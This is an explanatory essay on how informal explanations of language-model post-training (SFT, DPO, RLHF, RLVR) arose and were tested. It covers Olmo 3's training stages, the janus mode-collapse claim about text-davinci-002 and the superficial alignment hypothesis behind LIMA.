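# Informal explanations of why language-model post-training works: how they arose, spread and were tested

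## What post-training is and what counts as an informal explanation of it

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the text so far, split into chunks called tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. It writes by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. Developers first train it on trillions of tokens from the web, books and code. The result, called a base model, continues text, whether or not that answers a question. Lambert, a researcher who has helped build several open models, shows the difference further training makes in *Lecture 1*, the overview of his course. He gives two models the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which was built from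 that base model, answers in a full sentence, adds Bush's dates in office and stops.

Post-training is all the training that lies between those two models. According to Lambert's talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), the word began as OpenAI jargon and reached the public with GPT-4 in 2023. Lambert also cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. Researchers got post-training methods to work before they knew why they worked, and offered explanations in papers, lectures and blog posts. Researchers later tested some of these explanations in controlled experiments, and some failed the test.

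### One model, stage by stage

Most developers don't release their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage of training a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, so the family's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think 32B, is a good one to follow.

Pretraining took 5.5 trillion tokens of documents. The signal is the next token of the document itself: each update changes the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Then came "midtraining", 100 billion tokens per run of more select text, heavy on mathematics and code. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into this mix. The model's average on mathematics benchmarks went from 48.4 to 69.7 during midtraining, before any post-training at all. So the base model had already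 seen the sort of text that people usually credit post-training with introducing. (A shorter stage on long documents followed.)

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came next, on about 2.25 million prompts with example responses. Other reasoning models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, had written most of those responses. The loss is computed as in pretraining, except that the model learns to predict the response given the prompt. For a prompt x and an example response y, training minimizes the sum over tokens of −log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎), where π is the probability the model assigns to each token. The loss treats every token of the example as correct and has no term that marks a response as bad.

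The third step, direct preference optimization (DPO), supplies that missing half. It used 200,000 prompts, each with a response to prefer and a response to reject. Qwen 3 32B wrote the preferred ones, and Qwen 3 0.6B, some fifty times smaller, wrote the rejected ones. In its standard form the DPO loss for a preferred response w and a rejected response l is

−log σ( β log[π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x)] )

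Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured relative to the frozen copy's.

Olmo 3 used this method instead of the older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made this recipe standard, used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000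 prompts for the reinforcement learning, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), on about 105,000 prompts without example responses. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a program checks them. A computer algebra system compares mathematical answers with a reference, test cases check code, and small functions check whether the answer followed instructions about its form. For general chat, Ettinger and colleagues used another language model as judge, so those rewards were not strictly verifiable. The training signal for each answer is its reward minus the group's average. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The update then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong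 ones less so. If all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the group has no effect on the weights. This is one reason many people suspect that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already had.

Scores after each stage, from Ettinger and colleagues:

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RLVR, 750 steps | RLVR, 2,300 steps | Typical spread between repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
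| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 | 0.54 |
| IFEval (obeying checkable instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 | 0.88 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, judged by a model) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 1.24 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 0.16 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 0.22 |

The last column is a standard deviation, averaged over fourteen models, and by that measure the first three MMLU scores are too close to tell apart. Other differences are large and rather odd. DPO added nearly ten points on chat, and the longer reinforcement learning run erased the whole gain. Recall of facts rose by four points and then fell by six, though no stage was designed to teach or remove facts. Each stage started from the previous stage's weights and used new data as well as a new loss, so the table cannot show which of these changes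 was responsible.

### Whose text the model learns from

When a model is trained on an answer to a prompt such as "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence," the answer is on-policy if the model wrote it with its current weights, and off-policy if a person or another model wrote it. Who grades the answer makes no difference. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model, viewed as something that chooses what to write.) The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms this way and separates them from "offline" and "online", which describe when the data is collected. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, while online training keeps collecting data as it runs.

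The two distinctions usually coincide. SFT on Olmo's stored examples is off-policy and offline, and RLHF is on-policy and online. But if the model writes a thousand answers about the sky on Monday, raters rank them, and training runs on the stored pairs until Friday, the training is offline throughout, while the data are on-policy only for the first update. After that update, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers. If a larger model supplied fresh answers all week instead, the training would be online and off-policy.

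Authors use these terms loosely, so it helps to check what each one means. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses "online" for sampling from the current model, which is on-policy in the terms above. Ettinger and colleagues describe their own reinforcement learning as off-policy because their machines load new weights without pausing, so a long answer can begin under one set of weights and finish under another. Most people would still call that on-policy training, since using slightly stale answers is very different from using answers by a different model.

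Training on a model's own samples, known as on-policy data, takes a lot of compute. In the 32B run, Ettinger and colleagues used about five times as much compute to generate answers as to learn from them, and the hardware used for learning was idle three quarters of the time. Getting the same result from stored text would save most of that compute, so whether the model's own samples are necessary is a practical question as well as a theoretical one.

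### Two measures: KL divergence and pass@k

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To estimate it for a trained model and its starting point, one samples many responses from the new model, measures how much more likely each is under the new model than under the old one (on a logarithmic scale), and averages the results. Identical models give zero. Swapping the roles of the two models can change the result. Suppose the old model gives two answers about the sky equally often and the new one splits 90 to 10. Sampling from the new model gives a divergence of 0.37, while sampling from the old one gives 0.51. If the new model drops the second answer altogether, the first figure rises only to 0.69, but the second becomes infinite because the old model still produces an answer to which the new one gives zero probability. Whether a training method appears to "stay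 close" to the base model can therefore depend on which divergence is computed.

RLHF uses the divergence to penalize a model for moving away from its starting point. Tang and colleagues use it as a budget, comparing methods at equal distance from the starting model so that no method gets credit just for moving further. Neither use is required, and Ettinger and colleagues dropped the penalty from Olmo 3's reinforcement learning without seeing training become unstable.

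Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with chance p per sample, and the samples are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem only 5% of the time has a pass@64 of about 96%, because the chance that all 64 samples fail is 0.95⁶⁴, or just under 4%. The measure's usual form comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), in which OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. The paper shows three of the problems, with success chances of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. With 64 samples, the model would almost certainly solve the second problem but would solve the third only about 27% of the time.

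Putting a benchmark's average score into the formula can give a badly wrong answer, because the same average can come from very different sets of problems. If every problem has a 5% chance of being solved, pass@64 is 96%. If the model always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the rest, the average is also 5%, but the score stays at 5% however many samples one draws. Real benchmarks lie in between. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed on 128 mathematics problems that each one follows the formula, while the benchmark average improves far more slowly because some problems have a tiny chance of being solved. Even on one problem, estimating p from a handful of samples and applying the formula gives a biased answer. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples (200 in their case), count the c correct ones, and compute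 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C counts the ways of choosing k samples. They also found that the best sampling temperature, which sets how random the output is, was 0.2 for one try and 0.8 for a hundred with one of their models, so a comparison at a single temperature can favor small or large numbers of tries.

Pass@1 roughly measures the performance a user gets, while pass@k at large k is closer to measuring what a model can produce at all. Pass@k therefore became the main metric in the debate over what reinforcement learning adds.

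### Explanations that arrive before the test

In Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with a development version of the 7B model that averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). More SFT, on the preferred responses from the data for direct preference optimization (DPO), lowered the average to 64.5. DPO on the same responses, paired with bad responses from a small model, raised it to 72.9.

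"Run DPO on pairs like these after SFT" is a recipe. It may be excellent advice, but it doesn't explain why the training works. The three averages are a measured regularity, and they would remain true even if every theory about them were wrong. Ettinger and colleagues also suggest that copying the preferred responses no longer helped because they were weaker than the ones the model had already imitated. That is an informal explanation, or "folk explanation", meaning a causal account of a training success that circulates before anyone has run a controlled test of it. They label it a conjecture. It may well be right, but this isn't obvious, since the model that wrote those responses averages 83.2 on the same benchmarks. It would become a tested mechanism if someone varied the quality of the new responses relative to the old, kept everything else the same, and found that the harm disappeared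 where the conjecture predicts.

"Informal" describes the evidence for an explanation, not its tone or venue, so a refereed paper with equations can still contain an informal explanation. On a lecture slide headed "Intuition for training stages", Lambert describes pretraining as building knowledge and SFT as teaching the question-and-answer format. Another slide covers RLHF's reputation as "just style transfer", a version of the superficial alignment hypothesis. Intuitions are reasonable to teach when they are honestly labeled.

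Machine-learning papers tend not to label speculation as speculation. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) list the failure to separate explanation from speculation first among four bad habits of their field, and they quote Steinhardt's own papers as examples. They accept speculation that is clearly marked, and praise the paper that introduced dropout, a method of randomly switching off parts of a network, for confining its discussion of sexual reproduction to a section called "Motivation". They worry that guesses seem more authoritative when they appear alongside good results.

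Lipton and Steinhardt's main example is batch normalization, a 2015 technique that rescales the inputs to each layer of a neural network during training. It made networks train faster and became widely used. Its inventors, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", the way a layer's inputs keep changing as the layers before it learn. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that Ioffe and Szegedy never specified in their paper how to measure that change, but later authors described the explanation as well known.

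Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalization works by reducing shifts in the distribution of each layer's inputs. They trained an image classifier with batch normalization and added random noise after each normalized layer, whose mean and variance changed at every step. This caused more shifting than in a network without normalization, but the noisy network still trained almost as well as the same network without the noise, and clearly better than the network without normalization. They also measured the shift more broadly, by how much each layer's gradient changes when earlier layers update, and found that networks with batch normalization often had more of it. They proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights move, so that larger steps are safe. The textbook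 *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says the original motivation appears to be invalid, but that it deserves no more criticism than thousands of equally vague claims published every year.

Batch normalization itself came through unharmed. For three years its success had looked like evidence for the explanation, and it was no such thing.

### What a test has to do

An explanation needs to yield a prediction that could be wrong. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system working. Many slogans about post-training are hard to use that way until someone rewrites them.

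The experiment then has to change only the supposed cause. Tang and colleagues give a good example in their study of why training on a model's own samples beat training on stored pairs. They wrote down five candidate explanations in advance, calling them "intuitive (though maybe untrue)". They then compared two methods that used the same loss function and hyperparameters but took their responses from different sources. Comparing DPO with RLHF as people normally run them would have changed the loss, the reward model and the data at once.

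An explanation should be tested on more than one model family, and Tang and colleagues used only T5 models. Relying on one family is riskiest in reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues note that the leading open work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) builds on models whose pretraining data are secret. If those data included the test questions, a meaningless reward can appear to work as well as a correct one, and the result then reflects one company's midtraining rather than reinforcement learning.

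The measure also has to fit the claim. Pass@1 cannot show whether a model gained an ability or became more reliable at an old one, and a one-point difference is inconclusive on a benchmark that varies by a point between runs. Ettinger and colleagues report that reinforcement learning reached an average of 74.1 after DPO and 71.9 directly after SFT, but they note that these figures come from single runs.

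The best defense of informal explanations is that testing techniques separately costs money. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that the 2012 image-recognition paper that set off the deep learning boom combined several techniques without separating their effects, that some later proved unnecessary, and that waiting for the experiments might not have been worth it. Ettinger and colleagues likewise found reinforcement learning runs too long and expensive to test all their choices one by one.

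An explanation is confirmed when its prediction holds in controlled studies on more than one model family. It is confirmed within limits when the prediction holds only for certain tasks, model sizes or amounts of data, or has been tested only there. It is overturned when removing the supposed cause leaves the success intact, or when supplying the cause doesn't produce the success. It is undecided when good studies disagree, or when every study so far also changed something besides the supposed cause. Each verdict applies to a precise claim, since one slogan may contain two claims that get different verdicts. Internal covariate shift, read as unstable layer inputs, is overturned. The smoother-loss explanation that replaced it is confirmed within limits. It is supported by a proof under stated assumptions and by measurements, but Santurkar and colleagues took those measurements on one standard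 image network and some simplified linear ones.

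## The belief that RLHF narrowed GPT-3's output

In November 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus published an essay about text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The essay was originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". The term "mode collapse" comes from an older kind of image generator, which sometimes got stuck producing the same few pictures. The phenomenon janus described was real, but OpenAI had not trained this model with RLHF, and janus published a correction within weeks.

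### Bugs, random numbers and a lawyer who kept leaving

Text-davinci-002 repeatedly answered the question "Are bugs real?" in nearly the same words, saying that there is no one answer to this question. It often gave a single next token a probability above 99%. The original GPT-3 model, davinci, continued the same prompt in many different ways. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put much more on 97 than on other numbers.

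Some people suggested to janus that the narrow output was only the effect of a lower sampling temperature. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the text was still heading toward the same answer before it became incoherent. Janus also rewrote sentences in the middle of an answer and let the model continue. The model often incorporated the change smoothly, then finished with the same closing sentence as before.

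The example that most impressed janus was a comic story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, in which the lawyer kept leaving just as the plot got going. OpenAI's training examples probably contained nothing like this story, so the narrowing seemed to have spread well beyond them.

Some of the evidence was weaker than it looked. A reader reran the question about bugs and got the evasive answer only about 36% of the time. When the reader asked for a clear and concise answer, the model gave a straight one more than 95% of the time. Janus had also found that prompting the model to imitate a Python interpreter mostly fixed the problem with random numbers.

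RLHF was a plausible cause of the narrow output because a model does best in pretraining by spreading its probability as widely as real text varies, while reinforcement learning favors whatever scores highest. Janus later wrote that the match between this reasoning and the narrow output had added to their confidence, so the output they were trying to explain also served as evidence for their explanation.

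### How the mistake lasted

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes in its main text how the company used RLHF to make its InstructGPT models, and announces that these are now the default on its API. A footnote adds that the deployed versions were trained with a "similar but slightly different training method", which OpenAI would describe in a later publication. OpenAI's documentation listed text-davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model. Anyone who read the main text and the documentation but missed the footnote would conclude that text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF.

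Janus could not remember how the assumption had become unquestioned. For months they had talked with dozens of people about odd behaviors "due to RLHF", and nobody contradicted them. The essay thanks people at OpenAI and Anthropic for useful discussions. Janus thought they might have mistaken the silence of people who ought to know for confirmation. Others were making the same assumption in public, and Janus apologized for having helped to spread it. A moderator of the forum where the essay appeared had promoted it, and later said they probably wouldn't have done so had they known.

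Sources whom janus considered credible corrected the error, and OpenAI confirmed the correction in late November when it published an index of its models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, short for "feedback made easy", which was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations written by people and on model samples that human labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* explained at the time that the RLHF model was text-davinci-003, which was released after the essay.

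FeedME uses human feedback without reinforcement learning, since the model is trained to imitate a fixed set of texts and no reward model scores its new outputs. Selecting the texts can still narrow the output. Suppose two kinds of answer are equally common among the samples, and labelers give top marks to 60% of one kind and 20% of the other. Even before training, the first kind then makes up 75% of the training set and the second 25%.

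### What the correction changed

The essay had treated three claims as one: that the model's outputs had narrowed, that RLHF had caused the narrowing in this model, and that RLHF narrows outputs in general.

The correction didn't affect the observations of text-davinci-002, since they didn't depend on how OpenAI had trained it. It did invalidate the claim that RLHF was responsible in this model, at least as janus had stated it. The general claim that RLHF narrows a model's output lost its main example, but janus kept it because of two other cases. In one, OpenAI researchers had trained a summarizer so hard against its reward model that its summaries followed a single template, which included the non-word "postponees". In the other, which janus knew only by anecdote, a model rewarded for positive sentiment steered every story to a wedding party. Both cases took RLHF much too far, so they are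 poor evidence about an ordinary training run.

Jan Leike, who co-wrote OpenAI's announcement, told a reader that the samples labelers rated 7 out of 7 came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. OpenAI didn't disclose how it had trained those earlier models. If some were trained with RLHF and tended to repeat certain answers, text-davinci-002 may have picked up its habits by being trained to copy them, in which case RLHF would be an indirect cause.

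### Comparing entropy across the models

In early 2023 researchers at Conjecture, the AI safety company where janus had done the original work, compared the models' entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. For a random number it is zero if the model always chooses 97 and highest if all the numbers are equally likely. They compared text-davinci-002 with the RLHF model, text-davinci-003, and with the base model of both. (At first they used davinci as the base, until readers pointed out that the real one was code-davinci-002. Even the correction of a mistake about training history began with a mistake about training history.)

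The collapse to 97 appeared in text-davinci-002 but not in the RLHF model. Across four prompts, the researchers found that the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. When they gave davinci the story about the lawyer, the lawyer left in six of ten continuations there too. However, they sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive.

This was good evidence against a simple rule that RLHF lowers entropy, but it was little evidence about longer texts. All four entropy prompts asked for a number, and two of them imitated a computer terminal, a format in which janus had already found less narrowing. A model's stories can also all end in a wedding but get there in different ways, so that each word is hard to predict even though the ending is easy to predict. Some users complained that text-davinci-003 would write only rhyming, cheerful verse, and measuring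 the entropy of a random number doesn't test whether they were right.

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) examined 4,374 whole stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 were less and less able to write as different kinds of author. But OpenAI had changed more than one thing between versions, so this comparison couldn't isolate the effect of RLHF either.

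### Training the models under control

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, cite janus's essay as speculation and set out to test it. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, then trained it further with RLHF. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model before RLHF and 16 after. The RLHF summaries were much more alike in wording, and also in meaning as measured by a sentence-embedding model. On a third measure, based on contradictions and entailments between sentences, the two versions were about equally varied. Models from a second family, OPT, showed the same trends at several sizes.

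RLHF also made summaries of different posts more alike, though the effect was smaller. To test whether the reward model's preferences were enough to explain this, Kirk and colleagues had the SFT model write 16 summaries of each post and kept the one the reward model scored highest, with no further training. By the measures of wording and meaning, these summaries varied at least as much from post to post as the SFT model's ordinary ones. Selecting summaries with the reward model therefore didn't reproduce the loss of variety seen after training against it.

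In theory a stronger KL penalty should help. If π_ref is the model before RLHF, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of training is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

If the starting model writes two summaries equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1, the formula gives the better one 88% of their combined probability at β = 0.05, the value used in these experiments. Doubling β lowers that to 73%, so a higher penalty should make the summaries more varied. But when Kirk and colleagues raised the penalty, the summaries of a given post became less varied as well as worse. They don't explain why, but real training evidently doesn't produce the result the formula predicts.

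On general instruction following, early experiments showed no meaningful difference in diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspect the cause is their measures, which suit short texts and can be distorted by the longer answers RLHF models tend to write. That is plausible, but it means they haven't shown for instruction following, the task that matters most for chatbots, what they found for summarization. Their comparison also starts from the SFT model, so it can't show how much SFT had already reduced the base model's variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* follows each step of a controlled pipeline and finds that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and the variety of finished outputs. This may be why entropy measurements and users' impressions disagreed.

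### A preference for typical text

A newer explanation puts the blame on the human raters. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from psychological research showing that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters prefer typical text even when it is no better, the reward has two parts:

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + noise

Zhang and colleagues use the base model's log probability as a proxy for typicality, and α is the weight raters give to typicality. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. Both responses in a pair had the same correctness rating, but raters still tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5.

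Putting this reward into the formula for the best possible result raises the base model's probabilities to the power γ = 1 + α/β. If a base model tells one coffee joke 60% of the time and an equally good one 40% of the time, the split becomes 69 to 31 with γ = 2 and 88 to 12 with γ = 5. This sharpening would happen even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimization, because the bias is in the data. The same bias could have shaped text-davinci-002 without any RLHF, since raters who like typical text would presumably give it more sevens.

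The measurements make it likely that the bias exists, but they don't establish how much of the narrowing it causes. The estimates of α use the average log probability per token, while the derivation uses the log probability of the whole response, so one can't calculate the effect simply by inserting 0.57 into the derivation. A direct test would be to train one model on ordinary comparisons and another on comparisons with the bias removed, then see whether the second model's output stayed more varied.

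Zhang and colleagues propose a prompting method as a remedy, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes with a probability for each. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of ordinary prompting and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. So post-training had not erased the variety, whatever caused the narrowing. But most of the gain may come from asking for several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or slightly worse. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage with the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to state probabilities. However, the method's original prompt did slightly better than a plain request placed in the same position.

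*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) already presents the raters' bias as the established reason that RLHF and DPO reduce diversity.

### Tests on newer models

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows three versions of Olmo 3 over 15 tasks. The Think version, whose SFT data consist largely of reasoning written by other models, lost most of its variety of meaning during SFT. In the Instruct version, which used a broader mix of data, DPO accounted for more of the loss. The RL-Zero version, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average.

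Reinforcement learning had no uniform effect even within this one family. It increased the Think version's diversity on most tasks, but on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K it removed 37% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct version. RL-Zero's result shows that reinforcement learning does not always narrow output, but it does not show the same for RLHF, because RL-Zero learned from verifiable rewards. The versions also differ in both data and method, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either. Some of the lost diversity may not have been worth keeping, because many of a base model's varied answers to a mathematics problem are wrong. After SFT, the Think version kept only 36% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, where it was 92% accurate, but 54% on geometry problems, where it was 50% accurate.

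For reasoning tasks, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* also attributes the loss of diversity to SFT. Pass@1 rises during SFT while pass@k falls, and later reinforcement learning does not restore pass@k.

SFT doesn't have to narrow a model, however. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divide this by the same rate among the people the model should resemble. A ratio above 1 means the model is too repetitive. For example, *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. If it spreads its other answers evenly over the other six days, two of its answers match about 65% of the time, against 14% for a truly random choice, so the ratio is about 4.5.

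Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. On human solutions to programming problems, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved toward 1 from both sides. This happens because the gap between the model's and the people's chance of coinciding can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the people's distribution to the model's, so a model that fits its examples closely must also match their variety. By the same reasoning, a model fitted closely to a narrow set of top-rated samples would become narrow.

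### The verdict on each claim

The evidence partly confirms the claim that text-davinci-002's output had narrowed. Conjecture's researchers reproduced its tendency to output 97, but the effect depended heavily on the prompt, and the story about the lawyer turned out to be a poor example.

The claim that RLHF narrowed text-davinci-002 has been overturned, because OpenAI trained that model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model may still have inherited its habits from earlier RLHF models, but outsiders can't tell without knowing which models wrote the samples it was trained on and how OpenAI had trained those models.

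The general claim that RLHF narrows a model's output has been confirmed in some settings. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made summaries less varied than SFT did in two model families, but they found no such difference for instruction following. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a reference page on gwern.net, still introduces the phenomenon as a side effect of preference-learning methods such as RLHF, though it also mentions instruction tuning. RLHF can cause repetitive output, but a chatbot's repetitiveness is not evidence that its developer used RLHF.

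## The claim that alignment only teaches style

In May 2023 Zhou, Liu and colleagues, at Meta and three universities, reported in *LIMA* (short for "Less Is More for Alignment") that they had turned a base model into a competent assistant with 1,000 examples. Crowd workers rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. The researchers explained this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". On this view, alignment, meaning the post-training that makes a model a helpful assistant, teaches the model which of the many formats it has seen to use with users. They reasoned that if alignment is largely about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough. Researchers later applied the idea to reasoning, building similarly small datasets such as LIMO and s1.

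### How the claims come apart

The hypothesis is that capabilities come from pretraining and that alignment selects a format. Its corollary is that a few examples are enough for alignment. Success with few examples doesn't prove that the model already had the capabilities.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the knowledge cutoff of the Llama 3 8B base model. One was that Miley Cyrus had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The base model answered 8% of direct questions about these events correctly. After fine-tuning on the same 100 questions with their answers, it got 65% right. This is rote learning, since the test repeated the training questions, but it shows that a small number of examples can teach knowledge that pretraining can't have supplied. Accuracy also rose from 12% to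 37% on follow-up questions that were not in the training data, such as who Cyrus's father is.

A model might learn everything it needs for algebra in pretraining and still require 10,000 worked examples before it reliably uses what it learned. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the dispute to undefined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", and proposes measuring the length of the shortest program that adapts a model to a task.

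A separate question is whether the values a model learns in training carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training on scenarios like those in a test improved behavior on the test but not on separate audits. This finding does not show whether pretraining supplied the ability behind the trained behavior.

### What LIMA measured

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 1,000 examples. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves, in the voice of a helpful assistant. They tested LIMA on 300 new prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 written by a second group of authors. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with one from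 another model, and chose the better one or said that neither was significantly better.

The 43% counts those "neither" verdicts in LIMA's favor. An early forum critique, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, gives the wins and losses separately, and the ties follow from them:

| LIMA compared with | LIMA better | Neither | Other model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| text-davinci-003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
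| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

When the workers had a preference, they chose GPT-4 over LIMA 76% of the time. LIMA's result is respectable for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, but it is not close to parity.

The critique's larger objection is that Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks, so nobody could tell whether LIMA's code worked or its facts were right. One commenter replied that human judgment is generally better than most benchmarks, whose questions may have leaked into the training data, and that GPT-4 was the strongest model available for comparison. Another pointed out that alignment training rarely improves scores on exam benchmarks such as MMLU. If so, an unchanged MMLU score would have been consistent with the hypothesis but weak evidence for it. A task with checkable answers on which further training might help,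 such as mathematics, would have been a more useful addition.

The critique also treats a failure of the corollary as refuting the hypothesis. That conclusion is premature, partly because Zhou and colleagues never say how good a "sufficiently" tuned model has to be. LIMA gave safe responses to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts after training on only 13 examples of that kind. This result could support or refute the corollary, depending on the standard one sets.

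Alpaca is the most informative comparison in the table because it started from the same base model as LIMA and was trained on 52,000 examples. LIMA beat it easily. But the two datasets differ in quality as well as size, so Zhou and colleagues also tested size alone. They trained a 7B model on increasing amounts of filtered Stack Exchange data and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness on a six-point scale. A 16-fold increase in data did not improve the grades. However, the top grade calls for headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and none of the grade descriptions mentions correctness. If the extra data had made the model more accurate, the grades could easily have failed to show it.

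LIMA's best evidence that pretraining supplied the capabilities is the model's performance on tasks unlike its fine-tuning examples. It wrote a stand-up routine about a power company in the style of George Carlin, for instance, though no example resembled that task. Zhou and colleagues graded 20 answers to such unfamiliar prompts and found 45% excellent and 35% acceptable. They also added 30 conversations to the fine-tuning set, hardly enough to teach a model how conversation works, and this raised the share of excellent turns in test conversations from 45% to 76%. Unlike the model in the news experiment, which mostly learned what it was shown, LIMA did much that its examples didn't cover, and it probably learned to do so in pretraining.

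### Few words change, but which ones?

If alignment mainly changes style, an aligned model and its base model should choose the same word most of the time. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 prompts. For each token in the answers, they checked how highly the base model ranked it when given the same preceding text. The chat model's choice was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that often fell outside the top three were mostly words like "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In one answer about dogs, the key word "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length were all the base model's first choices.

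This is suggestive, but the base model always saw the opening that the chat model had written. After "Thank you for asking! The", it is much easier to continue like an assistant. The remaining disagreements also aren't negligible, since about 45 tokens in a 200-token answer would differ from the base model's first choice. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) draws a comparison with chess, where a weak engine may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet finding the other 5% and knowing what to play instead could be very complicated.

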